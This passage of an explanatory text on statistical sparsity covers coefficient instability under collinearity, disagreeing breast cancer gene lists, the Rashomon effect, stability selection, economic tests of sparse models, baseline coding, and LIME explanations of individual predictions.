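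With 200 observations per feature, the coefficients became much more stable, and the models explained about 74% of the variance in both training and test data, with no sign of overfitting. Yet similar features still had coefficients with opposite signs. For example, the mean and geometric mean of atomic mass correlate with the critical temperature in the same direction, but one had a positive coefficient and the other a negative one.

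A model with two features shows why. If their correlation is r and their correlations with a standardised outcome are R₁ and R₂, the least squares coefficients are

(R₁ + R₂)/(2(1 + r)) ± (R₁ − R₂)/(2(1 − r)),

with the plus sign for x₁ and the minus sign for x₂. As r approaches 1, the second term divides a small difference by a number close to zero. Take r = 0.95, R₁ = 0.80 and R₂ = 0.70. The two terms are 0.38 and 1, so the coefficients are 1.38 and −0.62. The second feature has a strong positive correlation with the outcome and a large negative coefficient. More data would not change this, because the formula already describes the whole population.

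With many features, the calculation magnifies patterns of alternating signs in the same way. Sharma and colleagues measure how severe this is with the variance inflation factor, 1/(1 − R²), where R² is the share of a feature's variance that the other features can predict. A factor above 10 is a common warning sign, and two features with a correlation of 0.95 have a factor of 1/0.0975, or 10.3. In the superconductor data, the weighted mean of atomic radius had a factor of about 10,000, which means the other features could predict it almost perfectly. It still had one of the largest coefficients in the model.

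Ridge regression reduced both problems. But the pattern of coefficients changed with the strength of the penalty even where accuracy hardly did, so accuracy could not show which pattern to read. The two-feature example behaves similarly:

| Method | Coefficient of x₁ | Coefficient of x₂ | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least squares | 1.38 | −0.62 | 68% |
| Ridge, λ = 0.05 | 0.88 | −0.13 | 65% |
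| Ridge, λ = 0.1 | 0.70 | 0.03 | 63% |
| x₁ only | 0.80 | 0 | 64% |

Opposite signs can also reflect a real effect rather than an artefact. The arithmetic mean of a set of atomic masses exceeds their geometric mean by more when the masses are more unequal, so a positive coefficient on one mean and a negative coefficient on the other might reflect a real effect of that inequality. Requiring similar features to have similar coefficients would rule this out in advance.

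Sharma and colleagues conclude that physicists who want to interpret a linear model should first select a smaller set of features. Their options include the lasso and removing features with very large inflation factors, and they leave it to future research to determine which works best. In the two-feature example, selection replaces a misleading coefficient of −0.62 with zero and lowers the explained variance by four percentage points. The zero is safer to publish if the analyst also names the dropped feature and reports its correlation of 0.95 with the one she kept.

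## Breast cancer gene lists that do not agree

When analysts choose from thousands of correlated features instead of two, they can select almost entirely different ones. This happened to two groups of cancer researchers in the early 2000s. Both wanted to predict which women with breast cancer would develop metastases (tumours elsewhere in the body) within five years, so that women at low risk could avoid unnecessary chemotherapy. They used microarrays, chips that measure how active thousands of genes are in a tumour sample.

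Laura van 't Veer and colleagues (2002) measured how strongly each gene's activity correlated with the outcome in 78 patients and kept the 70 genes with the strongest correlations. A follow-up study of 295 tumours confirmed that these genes predict survival. In *Gene-expression profiles to predict distant metastasis of lymph-node-negative primary breast cancer* (2005), Wang, Klijn and colleagues used data from 115 patients to choose 76 genes, which they tested on another 171 patients. Their model flagged 52 of the 56 women who developed metastases within five years, but also 60 of the 115 who did not. Its AUC was 0.69, and later researchers put the AUC of the 70-gene list at about 0.7.

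The two lists share three genes, only about 4% of either list. That is still more than we would expect by chance, since two random lists of these lengths, drawn from the same 22,000 genes, would share about a quarter of a gene on average.

### Many lists from one group of patients

The two groups used different chips, patients and statistical methods, any of which could explain the disagreement. Ein-Dor, Kela and colleagues (2005), in *Outcome signature genes in breast cancer*, removed all three differences by reanalysing van 't Veer's data with her group's method. Their analysis covered 96 patients and 5,852 genes whose activity varied enough to be useful.

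Ein-Dor and colleagues ranked the genes as before, using 77 of the original 78 training patients. Besides the model with the top 70 genes, they built one from genes 71 to 140, another from genes 141 to 210, and so on down the ranking. Seven of these models predicted as well as the one with the top 70, and the lowest used genes 701 to 770. They then repeated this with 1,000 random divisions of the patients into 77 for training and 19 for testing. In more than 70% of the divisions, at least one lower-ranked list made no more errors than the top 70. With only 19 test patients, one extra error changes the error rate by about five percentage points, so this result shows only that the lists predicted about equally well.

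The top 70 genes also changed depending on which patients were included. Any two groups of 77 drawn from the same 96 people have at least 58 people in common, but their top-70 lists shared only 33.7 genes on average. To imitate separate groups of patients, Ein-Dor and colleagues drew the 77 with replacement, so one patient could appear several times. The average overlap fell to 12.2 genes.

### How a small sample shuffles the ranking

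About 1,200 of the 5,852 genes were correlated with survival, though about a tenth of these were expected to be false positives. The leading genes had correlations between 0.3 and 0.5. With 77 patients, a measured correlation typically differs from its true value by about 0.1, which is large compared with the gaps between neighbouring genes in the ranking.

Suppose two genes have true correlations of 0.40 and 0.35, with independent errors. The difference between their measured correlations has a standard error of √2 × 0.1, or 0.14, so the weaker gene ranks higher in about 36% of samples. Quadrupling the number of patients halves this standard error, but the weaker gene still ranks higher 24% of the time. Reducing this to 5% would take about 1,700 patients, and a top-70 list depends on many such comparisons.

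Ein-Dor, Zuk and Domany (2006), in *Thousands of samples are needed to generate a robust gene list*, treated each measured correlation as a true value plus random noise and calculated how many genes two lists would share. A breast cancer study would need several thousand patients to reach a typical overlap of 50%.

Kim (2009), in *Effects of sample size on robustness and prediction accuracy*, compared gene lists derived from a pool of 1,372 real samples from eight data sets. Even when each list was based on 600 samples, the average overlap was only 17%. The lists' predictions agreed much more, and different lists based on 300 samples gave the same prediction for up to 95% of patients. All the samples came from the same type of microarray, so lists from separate laboratories may agree less often.

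Different genes can give the same prediction because they track the same processes in the tumour. *Meta-analysis of gene expression profiles in breast cancer* identified 524 genes associated with survival, and the activity of 71% of them rises and falls closely with that of genes involved in cell division. Many such genes become more active together in a fast-growing tumour, so a model can use almost any handful of them to measure the tumour's growth. *Pathway analysis reveals functional convergence of gene expression profiles in breast cancer* compares the 70-gene list with one based on wound healing. The lists share only two genes, but 142 sets of related genes from earlier cancer research are overrepresented in both.

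### Prediction, uniqueness and causes

A reader may draw three conclusions from a list of 70 genes, each of which needs its own evidence: that the list predicts well, that no other list would work, and that its genes drive the disease.

There is fairly good evidence that both lists predict outcomes in new patients, although an AUC of 0.7 means that the model ranks three in ten pairs of patients wrongly. *Predictive gene lists for breast cancer prognosis* cites research in which the 70 genes did no better than the Nottingham Prognostic Index, a standard clinical score that needs no gene measurements. *Gene expression variation to predict 10-year survival in lymph-node-negative breast cancer* tested both lists on a third group of patients. Both had some predictive value, but less than that of a 51-gene list that the researchers had chosen using the same group, which gave their list an advantage.

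The seven alternatives from one data set show that the lists are not unique. This matters little to a patient whose risk estimate would be the same with another list, but it matters more to a company choosing a gene to target with a drug.

Ein-Dor and colleagues warn that a gene's place on a predictive list is a poor guide to its role in cancer. NRAS, a gene known to make cancer more aggressive, ranked only 260th in van 't Veer's training data, so a search for drug targets among the top 70 would have missed it. Conversely, a gene on the list might be active because the tumour is growing fast, and blocking it then might not slow the growth.

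A significant association with survival is not enough to show that a gene list has captured the biology of the disease. *Most Random Gene Expression Signatures Are Significantly Associated with Breast Cancer Outcome* compares each of 47 published lists with 1,000 random lists of the same length. Only 18 of the 47 had a stronger association with survival than the best 5% of random lists, and 11 did worse than the median random list. However, when Wang and colleagues tested random sets of 76 genes, the average AUC was 0.515, barely better than guessing. The two results need not conflict, because an association can be statistically significant and still too weak to be useful.

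### The Rashomon effect

In his 2001 essay *Statistical Modeling: The Two Cultures*, Leo Breiman called the general problem the Rashomon effect, after the Kurosawa film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same events. In his example, an analyst wants the best linear regression with five features out of 30. There are 142,506 ways to choose the five, and usually many of the resulting models have a sum of squared errors within 1% of the lowest. These models may disagree about which features matter.

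Correlated features can easily produce this situation. Suppose the 30 features form five groups of six near copies, and the outcome depends on all five groups. A good model needs one feature from each group, so there are 6⁵ = 7,776 almost equally good models. If two analysts each picked one of these models at random, the two models would share no features about 40% of the time.

The Rashomon set is the set of all models in a class that predict almost as well as the best one:

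{f in F : L(f) ≤ L(f*) + ε},

where F is the class of models, L is the prediction error, f* is the best model and ε is the extra error that the analyst will accept. In the example, F contains the linear models with five nonzero coefficients. The L0 count is five for every model in the set, so it does not reveal how many alternatives there are. With the whole set, the analyst can see that every good model uses all five groups but that no single feature is essential. She can then choose the model whose features are cheapest to measure or easiest to explain.

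The seven alternative gene lists belong to a Rashomon set of this kind, because Ein-Dor and colleagues found them all using the same patients. Nobody could enumerate the whole set, since there are more than 10¹⁶⁰ ways to choose 70 genes from 5,852. Smaller problems are more manageable. FasterRisk already collects some of the near-best sparse models when it builds a risk score. In *Near-Optimal Decision Trees in a SPLIT Second* (2025), Babbar and colleagues extend a fast search for sparse decision trees to find sets of near-best trees. The search is thorough near the top of each tree and takes shortcuts near the leaves to save time.

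Analysts can also measure a feature's importance across the Rashomon set instead of in one model. In *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2019) propose reporting the least and the most that any good model relies on the feature. In the example with five groups, the minimum is zero for all 30 features, because each feature is omitted from at least one good model.

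In *A Principled Approach for Defining and Comparing Variable Importance Measures*, Reyero Lobo, Neuvial and Thirion (2025) start from the rule that a feature should have zero importance exactly when it adds no information about the outcome beyond what the other features provide. A near copy of another feature may then have almost no importance even though its group is indispensable. Whether that is desirable depends on the purpose. In their house-price example, the number of rooms and the floor area carry overlapping information. Someone interested in what each feature adds would discount both, while someone who only wants useful predictors would not. Their theory does not cover exact copies, and they suggest removing duplicates or choosing one representative from each group beforehand.

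### Scoring the agreement between lists

The simplest measure of selection stability is the share of features that two lists have in common. For the top-70 gene lists, this share was 48% when the groups of patients overlapped heavily and 17% when Ein-Dor and colleagues drew patients with replacement. The Jaccard index, which divides the number of shared features by the number that appear on at least one list, is about 0.32 in the first case and 0.10 in the second.

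Both measures tend to rise as the lists get longer, even if the choices are random. Two random lists of 3,000 genes out of 5,852 would share about half their genes. An analyst can correct for this with

(r − k²/p)/(k − k²/p),

where r is the number of shared features, k is the length of each list and p is the number of features available. The result is 1 for identical lists and averages 0 for random ones. With 70 genes out of 5,852, the expected overlap by chance is only 0.84 genes, so the correction hardly matters, and the scores are 0.48 and 0.16.

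None of these measures treats closely correlated genes as matches. Two lists that take different genes from the same correlated groups count as completely different, even if they give every patient the same prediction.

### Stability selection

An analyst with only one data set can still find out which features keep reappearing. Meinshausen and Bühlmann (2008), in *Stability Selection*, turned this idea into a way of choosing them:

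1. Draw half of the observations at random, without replacement.
2. Run the lasso, or another selection method, on that half and record the features it selects.
3. Repeat this about 100 times and calculate each feature's selection frequency, the share of halves on which the method selected it.
4. Keep the features whose frequency reaches a threshold, typically between 0.6 and 0.9.

If the analyst tries several penalties, each feature gets its highest frequency across them.

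Meinshausen and Bühlmann tested stability selection on 115 samples of a bacterium that makes vitamin B2, using the activity of 4,088 genes as features. They shuffled the values of all but six genes across the samples, which broke any link between those genes and vitamin production. An ordinary lasso, with its penalty chosen by cross-validation, selected 14 of the shuffled genes. With stability selection, the first four genes to stand out were all unshuffled.

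The method also limits the expected number of irrelevant features that the analyst keeps, V:

E(V) ≤ q²/((2π − 1)p),

where q is the average number of features selected on each half, π is the threshold, which must exceed one half, and p is the total number of features. If the lasso selected 70 of the 5,852 breast cancer genes on each half, a threshold of 0.9 would let through at most 4,900/(0.8 × 5,852), or about one irrelevant gene on average. A threshold of 0.6 would raise the limit to about four.

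The bound is easiest to explain when the analyst splits the data into two halves each time and uses both, as Shah and Samworth propose in *Variable selection with error control* (2011). If the lasso selects each irrelevant gene no more often than random guessing would, the gene's chance of selection on one half is at most 70/5,852, or 1.2%. The two halves share no patients, so the chance of selection on both is at most 1.2% squared, or about 0.014%.

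If a gene has a frequency of 0.9, the lasso failed to select it on a tenth of the halves. Those halves belong to at most a fifth of the pairs, so the lasso must have selected the gene on both halves in at least 80% of pairs. For an irrelevant gene, the share of pairs in which this happens averages at most 0.014%, so the probability that it reaches 80% is at most 0.014%/0.8, or about 0.018%. Multiplying by 5,852 genes gives the limit of about one. The limit holds for any number of pairs.

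The assumption about irrelevant genes is strong. It holds if the method treats all irrelevant genes alike and does no worse than guessing overall. But an irrelevant gene that is closely correlated with a relevant one is much more likely to be selected than the others. Meinshausen and Bühlmann acknowledge that real data may violate the assumption, though the bound held up well in their numerical tests.

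Subsampling alone does not help when the lasso consistently selects an irrelevant feature, as in Zhao and Yu's example with three features, because that feature will also have a high selection frequency. Meinshausen and Bühlmann therefore also propose a randomised lasso, which gives each feature a different random penalty on every run, for example up to five times the usual one. An irrelevant feature sometimes gets a heavy penalty and drops out, which lowers its frequency. In the vitamin data, the randomised lasso ranked all six unshuffled genes above every shuffled one.

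### Near copies that split the vote

Near copies can make stability selection perform worse than the lasso alone. Faletto and Bien (2022), in *Cluster Stability Selection*, prove this for a case with three features. The outcome is

y = βZ + x₃ + noise,

where β is slightly larger than 1, so Z matters more than x₃. The analyst cannot observe Z, but she has x₁ and x₂, each of which equals Z plus a little noise of its own.

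As the lasso's penalty falls from a high value, features enter the model one at a time. Either x₁ or x₂ enters first, depending on which happens to have the stronger correlation with y in that half of the data. If it is x₁, there is little left for x₂ to explain, so x₃ enters next. Suppose the analyst takes the first two features from each half. With enough data, the frequencies approach these values:

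| Feature or group | Selection frequency | Kept at a threshold of 0.6? |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 0.5 | No |
| x₂ | 0.5 | No |
| x₃ | 1 | Yes |
| x₁ or x₂, counted as one group | 1 | Yes |

Stability selection keeps only x₃ and loses the stronger signal, although the lasso would have kept one of its copies. With ten equally good copies, each would be selected only about a tenth of the time. Faletto and Bien simulated such a case with 200 observations and 100 features. Ten features had a correlation of 0.9 with Z, ten others had weaker effects of their own, and 80 were noise. Any one of the copies would have been the best single predictor, but many of the weaker features were selected more often. For most model sizes, stability selection predicted worse than the lasso.

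The remedy is to cluster the features before counting. The analyst can define the clusters from knowledge of the subject or find them with a clustering algorithm. A cluster counts as selected on a given half if the lasso selects at least one of its members. The cluster of x₁ and x₂ then has a frequency near 1 and passes the threshold. Faletto and Bien show that the limits on unwanted selections also apply to clusters. However, the clusters may be unstable if the analyst has to estimate them from a small sample.

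For the final regression, the analyst replaces each selected cluster with an average of its members, weighted equally or by how often the lasso selected them. Averaging cancels some of the members' noise. If ten members each have a correlation of 0.90 with Z and their errors are independent, their average has a correlation of 0.99. The average needs only one coefficient, but a laboratory still has to measure all ten members. The analyst can instead keep only the member that the lasso selected most often, which saves nine measurements but loses the accuracy gained by averaging.

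## Whether economic data support sparse models

The breast cancer studies found many short gene lists that predicted about equally well, but they did not show whether the outcome depends on only a few genes. In *Economic Predictions with Big Data: The Illusion of Sparsity*, Giannone, Lenza and Primiceri (2021) examined whether outcomes in six well-known economic data sets depend on only a few predictors. They found clear support for a sparse model in only one.

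### A prior that allows either answer

The lasso cannot test whether the truth is sparse, because it sets coefficients to zero either way, and ridge regression hardly ever does. Giannone and colleagues therefore used a Bayesian model. It starts from a prior, a probability distribution over the coefficients before anyone looks at the data, and updates it to a posterior. Under their prior, each coefficient is

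- zero with probability 1 − q, or
- a draw from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance σ²γ² with probability q,

where σ² is the variance of the noise. The value of q controls how many features enter the model, and γ controls how large their coefficients tend to be. A small γ pulls coefficients towards zero, and setting q to 1 gives ridge regression.

The data determine both numbers. Giannone and colleagues made every q between 0 and 1 equally likely in advance, and did the same for the share of the outcome's variance that the features explain. With k standardised features, that share is

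R² = qkγ²/(qkγ² + 1).

Suppose 100 features explain half the variance, so that 100qγ² = 1. The prior then favours neither a model with around five fairly large coefficients (q = 0.05, γ ≈ 0.45) nor one with 100 small coefficients (q = 1, γ = 0.1).

In simulated data with 200 observations and 100 features, of which 5, 10 or all 100 mattered, the method's estimates of q were close to the true values unless the features explained very little of the outcome. Then the estimates clustered near zero, so the method would, if anything, overstate sparsity.

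### Six data sets

The six applications differ widely in size and subject:

| Data set | Outcome | Candidate features | Observations | Most likely q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Macro 1 | Monthly growth of US industrial production | 130 | 659 | About 0.23 |
| Macro 2 | Countries' economic growth, 1960 to 1985 | 60 | 90 | At or near 1 |
| Finance 1 | Yearly return on US shares above Treasury bills | 16 | 68 | 1, but almost any value fits |
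| Finance 2 | Monthly returns on individual US shares | 144 | About 1.4 million | Between the extremes |
| Micro 1 | Change in murder rates in US states | 284 | 576 | Close to 0 |
| Micro 2 | US appeal rulings on government seizure of property | 138 | 312 | At or near 1 |

Only the murder data favoured a sparse model. Squared income appeared in 65% of the models drawn from the posterior, another feature appeared in about 10%, and the rest appeared rarely. For industrial production, an inclusion probability q of 0.23 implies about 30 features, but the posterior did not concentrate on any particular set of 30, and no feature was consistently absent.

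Giannone and colleagues also tested predictions on held-out data. For industrial production, they fitted the models to the years up to 1969 and forecast 1970, then kept adding a year and forecasting the next, 45 times in all. Except for murder rates, averages over models with at most five or ten features generally predicted worse than averages over models of every size. Single small models, including those the lasso selected, usually did worse still.

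### Why a short list appears anyway

Much of the uncertainty about which features belong in the model comes from correlation between them. In the earlier example, 30 features form five groups of six near copies. If each group has an effect of 1 and the posterior spreads evenly over all the good models with five features, each feature has only a 17% chance of inclusion.

Larger models with smaller coefficients can fit just as well. Replacing a coefficient of 1 on one feature with 1/6 on each of its six copies barely changes the predictions, so 30 small coefficients can predict nearly the same values as five large ones. Giannone and colleagues found this trade-off in their data, where a higher q went with a smaller γ. They concede that the same trade-off can make their posterior favor a dense model when the true model is sparse, if many irrelevant features can together approximate a few relevant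 ones.

The lasso returns one set of coefficients, so its user sees one list from this Rashomon set and nothing about the others. It can also return a misleadingly short list when the features are uncorrelated. Suppose each of 100 uncorrelated features has a coefficient of 0.1 and the noise has a variance of 1. Together they explain half the variance, but each explains only 0.5%. With 200 observations, each least squares coefficient has a standard error of about 0.07. The theoretical penalty that Giannone and colleagues used for the lasso in their simulations becomes a soft threshold of

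1.1 × 0.071 × 3.48 = 0.27,

where 3.48 allows for the risk of false positives among 100 features. Few estimates of a true coefficient of 0.1 will reach 0.27. On average, the methods give these results:

| Method | Features kept | Share of explainable variance captured |
|---|---|---|
| Lasso, theoretical penalty | About 1 | Under 1% |
| Lasso, best penalty for prediction | About 90 | 55% |
| Ridge, best penalty for prediction | 100 | 67% |

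A reader of the first model would think that very few features matter, but all 100 do. In the simulations by Giannone and colleagues, the lasso also greatly overstated sparsity when every feature mattered. When they forced q to be low in the real data, some features dropped out more consistently and others stood out. An analyst who assumes that few features matter will therefore tend to find a clearer list of important features than the data justify.

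### How far the result depends on the prior

Fava and Lopes (2020) responded to an earlier version of the paper in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Sparsity*. They argued that the prior itself tends to produce dense models, because it makes tiny coefficients hard to distinguish from zero.

Suppose q is 0.5 and a feature's least squares coefficient is exactly zero. If the feature is uncorrelated with the others, the data multiply its odds of inclusion by 1/√(1 + nγ²), where n is the number of observations. With 68 observations and a γ of 1, the probability of inclusion falls from 50% to 11%. With a γ of 0.1, it falls only to 44%, because the coefficient would probably be tiny if the feature were included, and a tiny coefficient fits the data almost as well as none.

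Fava and Lopes added two columns of random numbers to each of the five data sets other than Finance 2. In the murder data, the model included these useless features in only 1.6% and 3.9% of draws. It included them in 56% and 55% of draws in the data on countries' growth, and in 71% and 48% in the yearly share returns. Fava and Lopes made only one pair of columns for each data set, so another pair might have given different figures, but inclusion in half the draws is weak evidence that a feature matters.

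They then replaced the normal distribution for nonzero coefficients with a t-distribution, which makes very large coefficients more likely. With the heaviest-tailed version, only 7 of the 130 features for industrial production appeared in more than half the draws. For the property rulings, the number fell from 106 to 30 out of 138. The same data can therefore look sparse or dense depending on the choice of distribution, which few economists would have a strong opinion about.

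This is a good objection to treating a high q as proof that most features matter. It is weaker against the claim that the data fail to establish sparsity, and Fava and Lopes agree that economists should not simply assume sparsity. Giannone and colleagues had tried a mixture of two normal distributions, one wide and one narrow, and got similar results. Their forecasts are also harder to dismiss as a product of the prior, because they compared these forecasts with those from the lasso and several other selection methods.

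### The bet on sparsity

An analyst might assume sparsity without believing that the data support it. Hastie, Tibshirani and Friedman proposed this "bet on sparsity" in their 2001 textbook *The Elements of Statistical Learning*. In Tibshirani's summary, quoted by Gelman (2013), methods with an L1 penalty can estimate the coefficients efficiently if the truth is sparse. If the truth is dense, no method can recover the coefficients without a lot of data for each coefficient, so the analyst loses little by betting on sparsity.

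The lecture slides *STK-IN4300 The bet on sparsity principle Statistical Learning* say that ridge does better than the lasso when many features have small effects, but that the model explains little in that case. That is often true, but in the example with 100 small effects, ridge captured two thirds of the explainable variance, although its individual coefficients were unreliable. Betting on sparsity is therefore more attractive for estimating coefficients than for prediction.

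Gelman asks what the bet on sparsity means in social science, where he thinks no coefficient is truly zero. One answer is that a sparse model can be a useful approximation. *Combining Shrinkage and Sparsity in Conjugate Vector Autoregressive Models* (2020) argues for setting some coefficients to zero in US economic forecasts even where the evidence for sparsity is weak. But a forecaster cannot infer from a useful approximation which influences on the economy are absent.

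Tibshirani's summary also includes the condition that the truth is sparse "in some basis", meaning under some definition of the features. An analyst who bets on sparsity has to choose that definition, and often does so without noticing.

### Three regions and a baseline

Suppose average weekly pay is £500 in the North, £500 in the Midlands and £600 in the South. An analyst can record region with indicators, features that equal 1 for people in a given region and 0 for everyone else. The three indicators always add up to 1, so in a regression with a constant one of them is redundant. The analyst drops it, and that region becomes the baseline:

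| Baseline | Constant | North | Midlands | South | Nonzero coefficients |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| North | 500 | – | 0 | 100 | 1 |
| Midlands | 500 | 0 | – | 100 | 1 |
| South | 600 | −100 | −100 | – | 2 |

All three versions predict the same pay for everyone, so they fit equally well in ordinary regression. The L0 count doubles when the South is the baseline.

The choice of baseline also changes what a penalised method predicts. Suppose the regions have equal populations and the lasso minimises half the mean squared error plus 10 times the sum of the absolute coefficients. With the North as the baseline, the lasso shrinks the South's advantage from £100 to £55. With the South as the baseline, it shrinks the advantage to £10, because describing the same gap takes two coefficients and the penalty applies to both.

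Centring a variable can also change the number of nonzero coefficients when a model includes squares. The function (x − 1)² has one nonzero coefficient if the feature is (x − 1)², but two and a constant if the features are x and x², because it expands to x² − 2x + 1.

### How much the estimates move

In *The Fragility of Sparsity*, Kolesár, Müller and Roelsgaard (2023) measured the effect of such choices in three published applications. Each application estimates the effect of one variable, the treatment, while controlling for hundreds of others. The sparse methods select the controls that help predict the outcome or the treatment, then run an ordinary regression with only those controls.

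The first application asks whether legal abortion reduced crime, using the same data as Micro 1. The second asks whether the deaths of white soldiers in the Second World War opened semi-skilled jobs to Black workers in the American South. The third relates voters' moral values to their support for Donald Trump. Kolesár and colleagues changed only which redundant columns they dropped, including which categories served as baselines. Standard errors are in brackets:

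| Outcome | Ordinary regression | Original sparse estimate | Range of sparse estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violent crime | 0.006 (0.755) | −0.160 (0.112) | −0.216 to −0.109 |
| Property crime | −0.154 (0.223) | −0.110 (0.045) | −0.137 to −0.054 |
| Murder | 2.240 (2.819) | −0.131 (0.146) | −0.225 to −0.061 |
| Black workers in semi-skilled jobs | 0.118 (0.126) | 0.548 (0.167) | 0.242 to 0.657 |
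| Trump vote compared with earlier Republicans | −3.676 (1.416) | −1.921 (0.941) | −2.120 to −1.840 |
| Trump vote in 2016 | −12.399 (1.357) | −12.335 (1.050) | −12.357 to −11.955 |
| Trump vote in the primaries | −5.318 (2.660) | −7.778 (1.544) | −8.618 to −7.716 |

The crime estimates moved by 1.2 to 1.9 standard errors, the jobs estimate by more than three, and the voting estimates by a third to a half of a standard error. For violent crime, the original estimate links a typical difference in abortion rates between states to about 16% less crime, but other choices give 11% to 22%. When Kolesár and colleagues also varied where they centred the controls before taking powers, the violent crime estimate ranged from −0.239 to 0.107, so its sign was uncertain.

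They also tested sparsity directly. If sparsity holds, the lasso should fit nearly as well as ordinary regression with every control, and the two methods should give similar estimates of the treatment effect. At least one test rejected sparsity for six of the seven outcomes. For murder, the tests rejected sparsity in the model that predicts abortion rates but not in the model that predicts murder rates. The murder-rate result agrees with Giannone and colleagues, who modelled only murder rates. But a sparse model of the outcome is not enough for a method that also needs a sparse model of the treatment, which here is the abortion rate.

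Analysts accept these risks partly to get smaller standard errors, but the gain is often slight. Under fairly standard assumptions, sparsity can at best multiply the standard error by √(1 − p/n), where p is the number of controls and n the number of observations. With one control for every five observations, this reduces the standard error by about 11%. Among 47 highly cited papers that used sparse methods, about 62% had fewer controls per observation than this, and 76% did not report exactly how the controls were coded. Kolesár and colleagues recommend ordinary regression unless the number of controls is close to or exceeds the number of observations.

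Trying every baseline would not always uncover a sparse model. Suppose pay depends on age only through a jump at 45, and the data cover ages 25 to 64. With an indicator for each year of age except the baseline, the model has 20 nonzero coefficients whichever baseline is used, because pay at 20 ages differs from pay at the baseline age. A model with a single indicator for being 45 or older has one nonzero coefficient, but an analyst would have to know about the jump, or guess it, to choose that indicator.

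Anyone can reduce the count to one by defining a new feature after fitting the model. The bank could call the weighted sum of its three features "creditworthiness" and write its model as 40 + creditworthiness, and every applicant would get the same score as before. Giannone and colleagues therefore ask about sparsity only for features chosen before looking at the outcome. The L0 count is defined only for a function together with a chosen set of features.

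## Explaining one prediction with a few features

An analyst can leave a complicated model as it is and limit the number of features in an explanation of a single prediction. The L0 count then measures the complexity of the explanation, not the model.

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, a widely used method of this kind. One example in the paper is a classifier that decides whether a post in an internet discussion group is about Christianity or atheism. The classifier is a support vector machine, which can draw curved boundaries between classes, and it correctly classified 94% of the posts held back for testing.

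### How LIME explains a newsgroup post

To explain why the classifier assigned one post to atheism, LIME goes through these steps:

1. List the distinct words in the post. Each word becomes a feature that equals 1 if the word is present and 0 if it is missing.
2. Make thousands of altered copies of the post by deleting words at random, a few from some copies and many from others.
3. Run the classifier on every copy and record its probability of atheism.
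4. Give each copy a weight that depends on how close it is to the original.
5. Choose K words with the lasso, by lowering its penalty until K coefficients are nonzero.
6. Refit the coefficients of those K words by weighted least squares, which undoes the lasso's shrinkage.

The weight of a copy z is exp(−D²/σ²), where D is its distance from the original and σ sets how quickly the weight falls with distance. For text, Ribeiro and colleagues use cosine distance. If a post has 100 distinct words, each used once, a copy that keeps 81 of them is at a distance of 0.1 and a copy that keeps 25 is at 0.5. With σ = 0.25, the two copies have weights of 0.85 and 0.02.

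The aim of the whole procedure is to minimise

Σ_z π(z)(f(z) − g(z))² + Ω(g),

where f is the classifier, g is the linear surrogate and π(z) is the weight of copy z. Ω(g) is the complexity of the surrogate, which Ribeiro and colleagues set to zero if g has at most K nonzero coefficients and to infinity if it has more. This is a hard limit like the one on the seizure score. Steps 5 and 6 only approximate the minimum, because there are about 1.2 billion ways to choose six words from 100.

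For one post, the explanation included the words "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with religion or atheism. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training posts, and 99% of those were about atheism. The classifier was relying on incidental details of how the posts were formatted. When the researchers removed the headers, it relied on the names of people who posted often, which would not help it classify new text either.

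### Early tests on users

Ribeiro and colleagues tested whether such explanations help people find faults in models. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk compared the newsgroup classifier with a version trained on cleaned data. The original was more accurate on newsgroup posts (94.0% against 88.6%) but less accurate on a new collection of web pages about the two subjects (57.3% against 69.0%). The workers saw six posts with six words highlighted in each and were good at picking the version that did better on the web pages. They also did well with a simpler method that deletes the most influential words until the prediction changes, but they did better with LIME.

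Other workers marked words that the original classifier should ignore. After three rounds, which took about eleven minutes in all, the retrained classifiers were much more accurate on the web pages.

The third test used an image classifier that the researchers had deliberately trained to recognise snow instead of wolves. The classifier labelled a husky in the snow as a wolf. Of 27 graduate students who had studied machine learning, 10 trusted the classifier before they saw the explanations and 3 did afterwards. The number who mentioned snow as a possible cue rose from 12 to 25. The same students answered both times, so some of the change may have come from thinking about the question again.

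In all these tests, a user could spot the problem from a suspicious word or a patch of snow. A prediction that depends on many small influences is harder to explain briefly.

### What a short surrogate leaves out

Subhash and colleagues note that faithfulness and low complexity often conflict. How much they conflict depends on how the model spreads its weight across words. Suppose a classifier adds up the effects of 20 words for posts similar to the original, and each altered copy keeps or loses each word with equal probability. If all 20 words have the same effect, a surrogate with six words captures 6/20, or 30%, of the variance in the classifier's output. It gives a coefficient of zero to 14 words that matter just as much as the six it includes. If each word instead has half the effect of the one before, the best six-word surrogate has the same L0 count of six but captures 99.98% of the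 variance.

A surrogate can also give an important feature a coefficient of zero even when the limit on features leaves room for it. Suppose a classifier outputs 1 when exactly one of two words is present and 0 otherwise. If each copy keeps each word half the time, adding a word raises the output as often as it lowers it, so the linear fit gives both words a coefficient of zero, although together they completely determine the output. If each word is kept 80% of the time, both coefficients become −0.6. The explanation therefore depends on how much the copies differ from the original, which the analyst controls through σ.

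Ribeiro and colleagues suggest showing users how well the surrogate fits the altered copies. A reader would then know, for example, that six words captured only 30% of the variance, but not which other words mattered.

The researchers tested the faithfulness of LIME's explanations on logistic regressions and decision trees that classified book and DVD reviews. Because these models are simple, the researchers knew which words each prediction used, and LIME recovered more than 90% of them. However, no prediction used more than ten words, and each explanation could name ten. If a prediction used 50 words, a ten-word explanation could recover at most 20% of them.

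### Unrealistic inputs and unstable choices

LIME fits its surrogate to altered inputs, many of which could never occur. The words "Posting" and "Host" both come from the same header line, so real posts tend to have both or neither, but LIME deletes them separately.

Two normally distributed features with a variance of 1 and a correlation of 0.95 differ by more than one standard deviation in about 0.16% of real cases. If an explanation method varies each feature separately, they differ by that much in 48% of the cases it generates. The model's training data contained almost no such cases, so its output for them may be arbitrary, yet they make up nearly half the data used to fit the surrogate. A dishonest bank could exploit this by using a biased formula for realistic applicants and a harmless one for impossible combinations of features. A surrogate fitted largely to impossible applicants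 could then look harmless too.

Because the copies are random, a second run of LIME can select different words. Ribeiro and colleagues describe the method as fairly robust to this sampling noise, since distant copies get little weight. But the weighting doesn't help when words matter equally. In the example with 20 equally important words, the lasso selects six by chance, and two runs would share only 1.8 words on average. Making more copies would not change this, because the words are exactly tied. As with the breast cancer gene lists, the two lists would fit about equally well, and an analyst could repeat the procedure and report how often each word appears.

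### When no score is exactly zero

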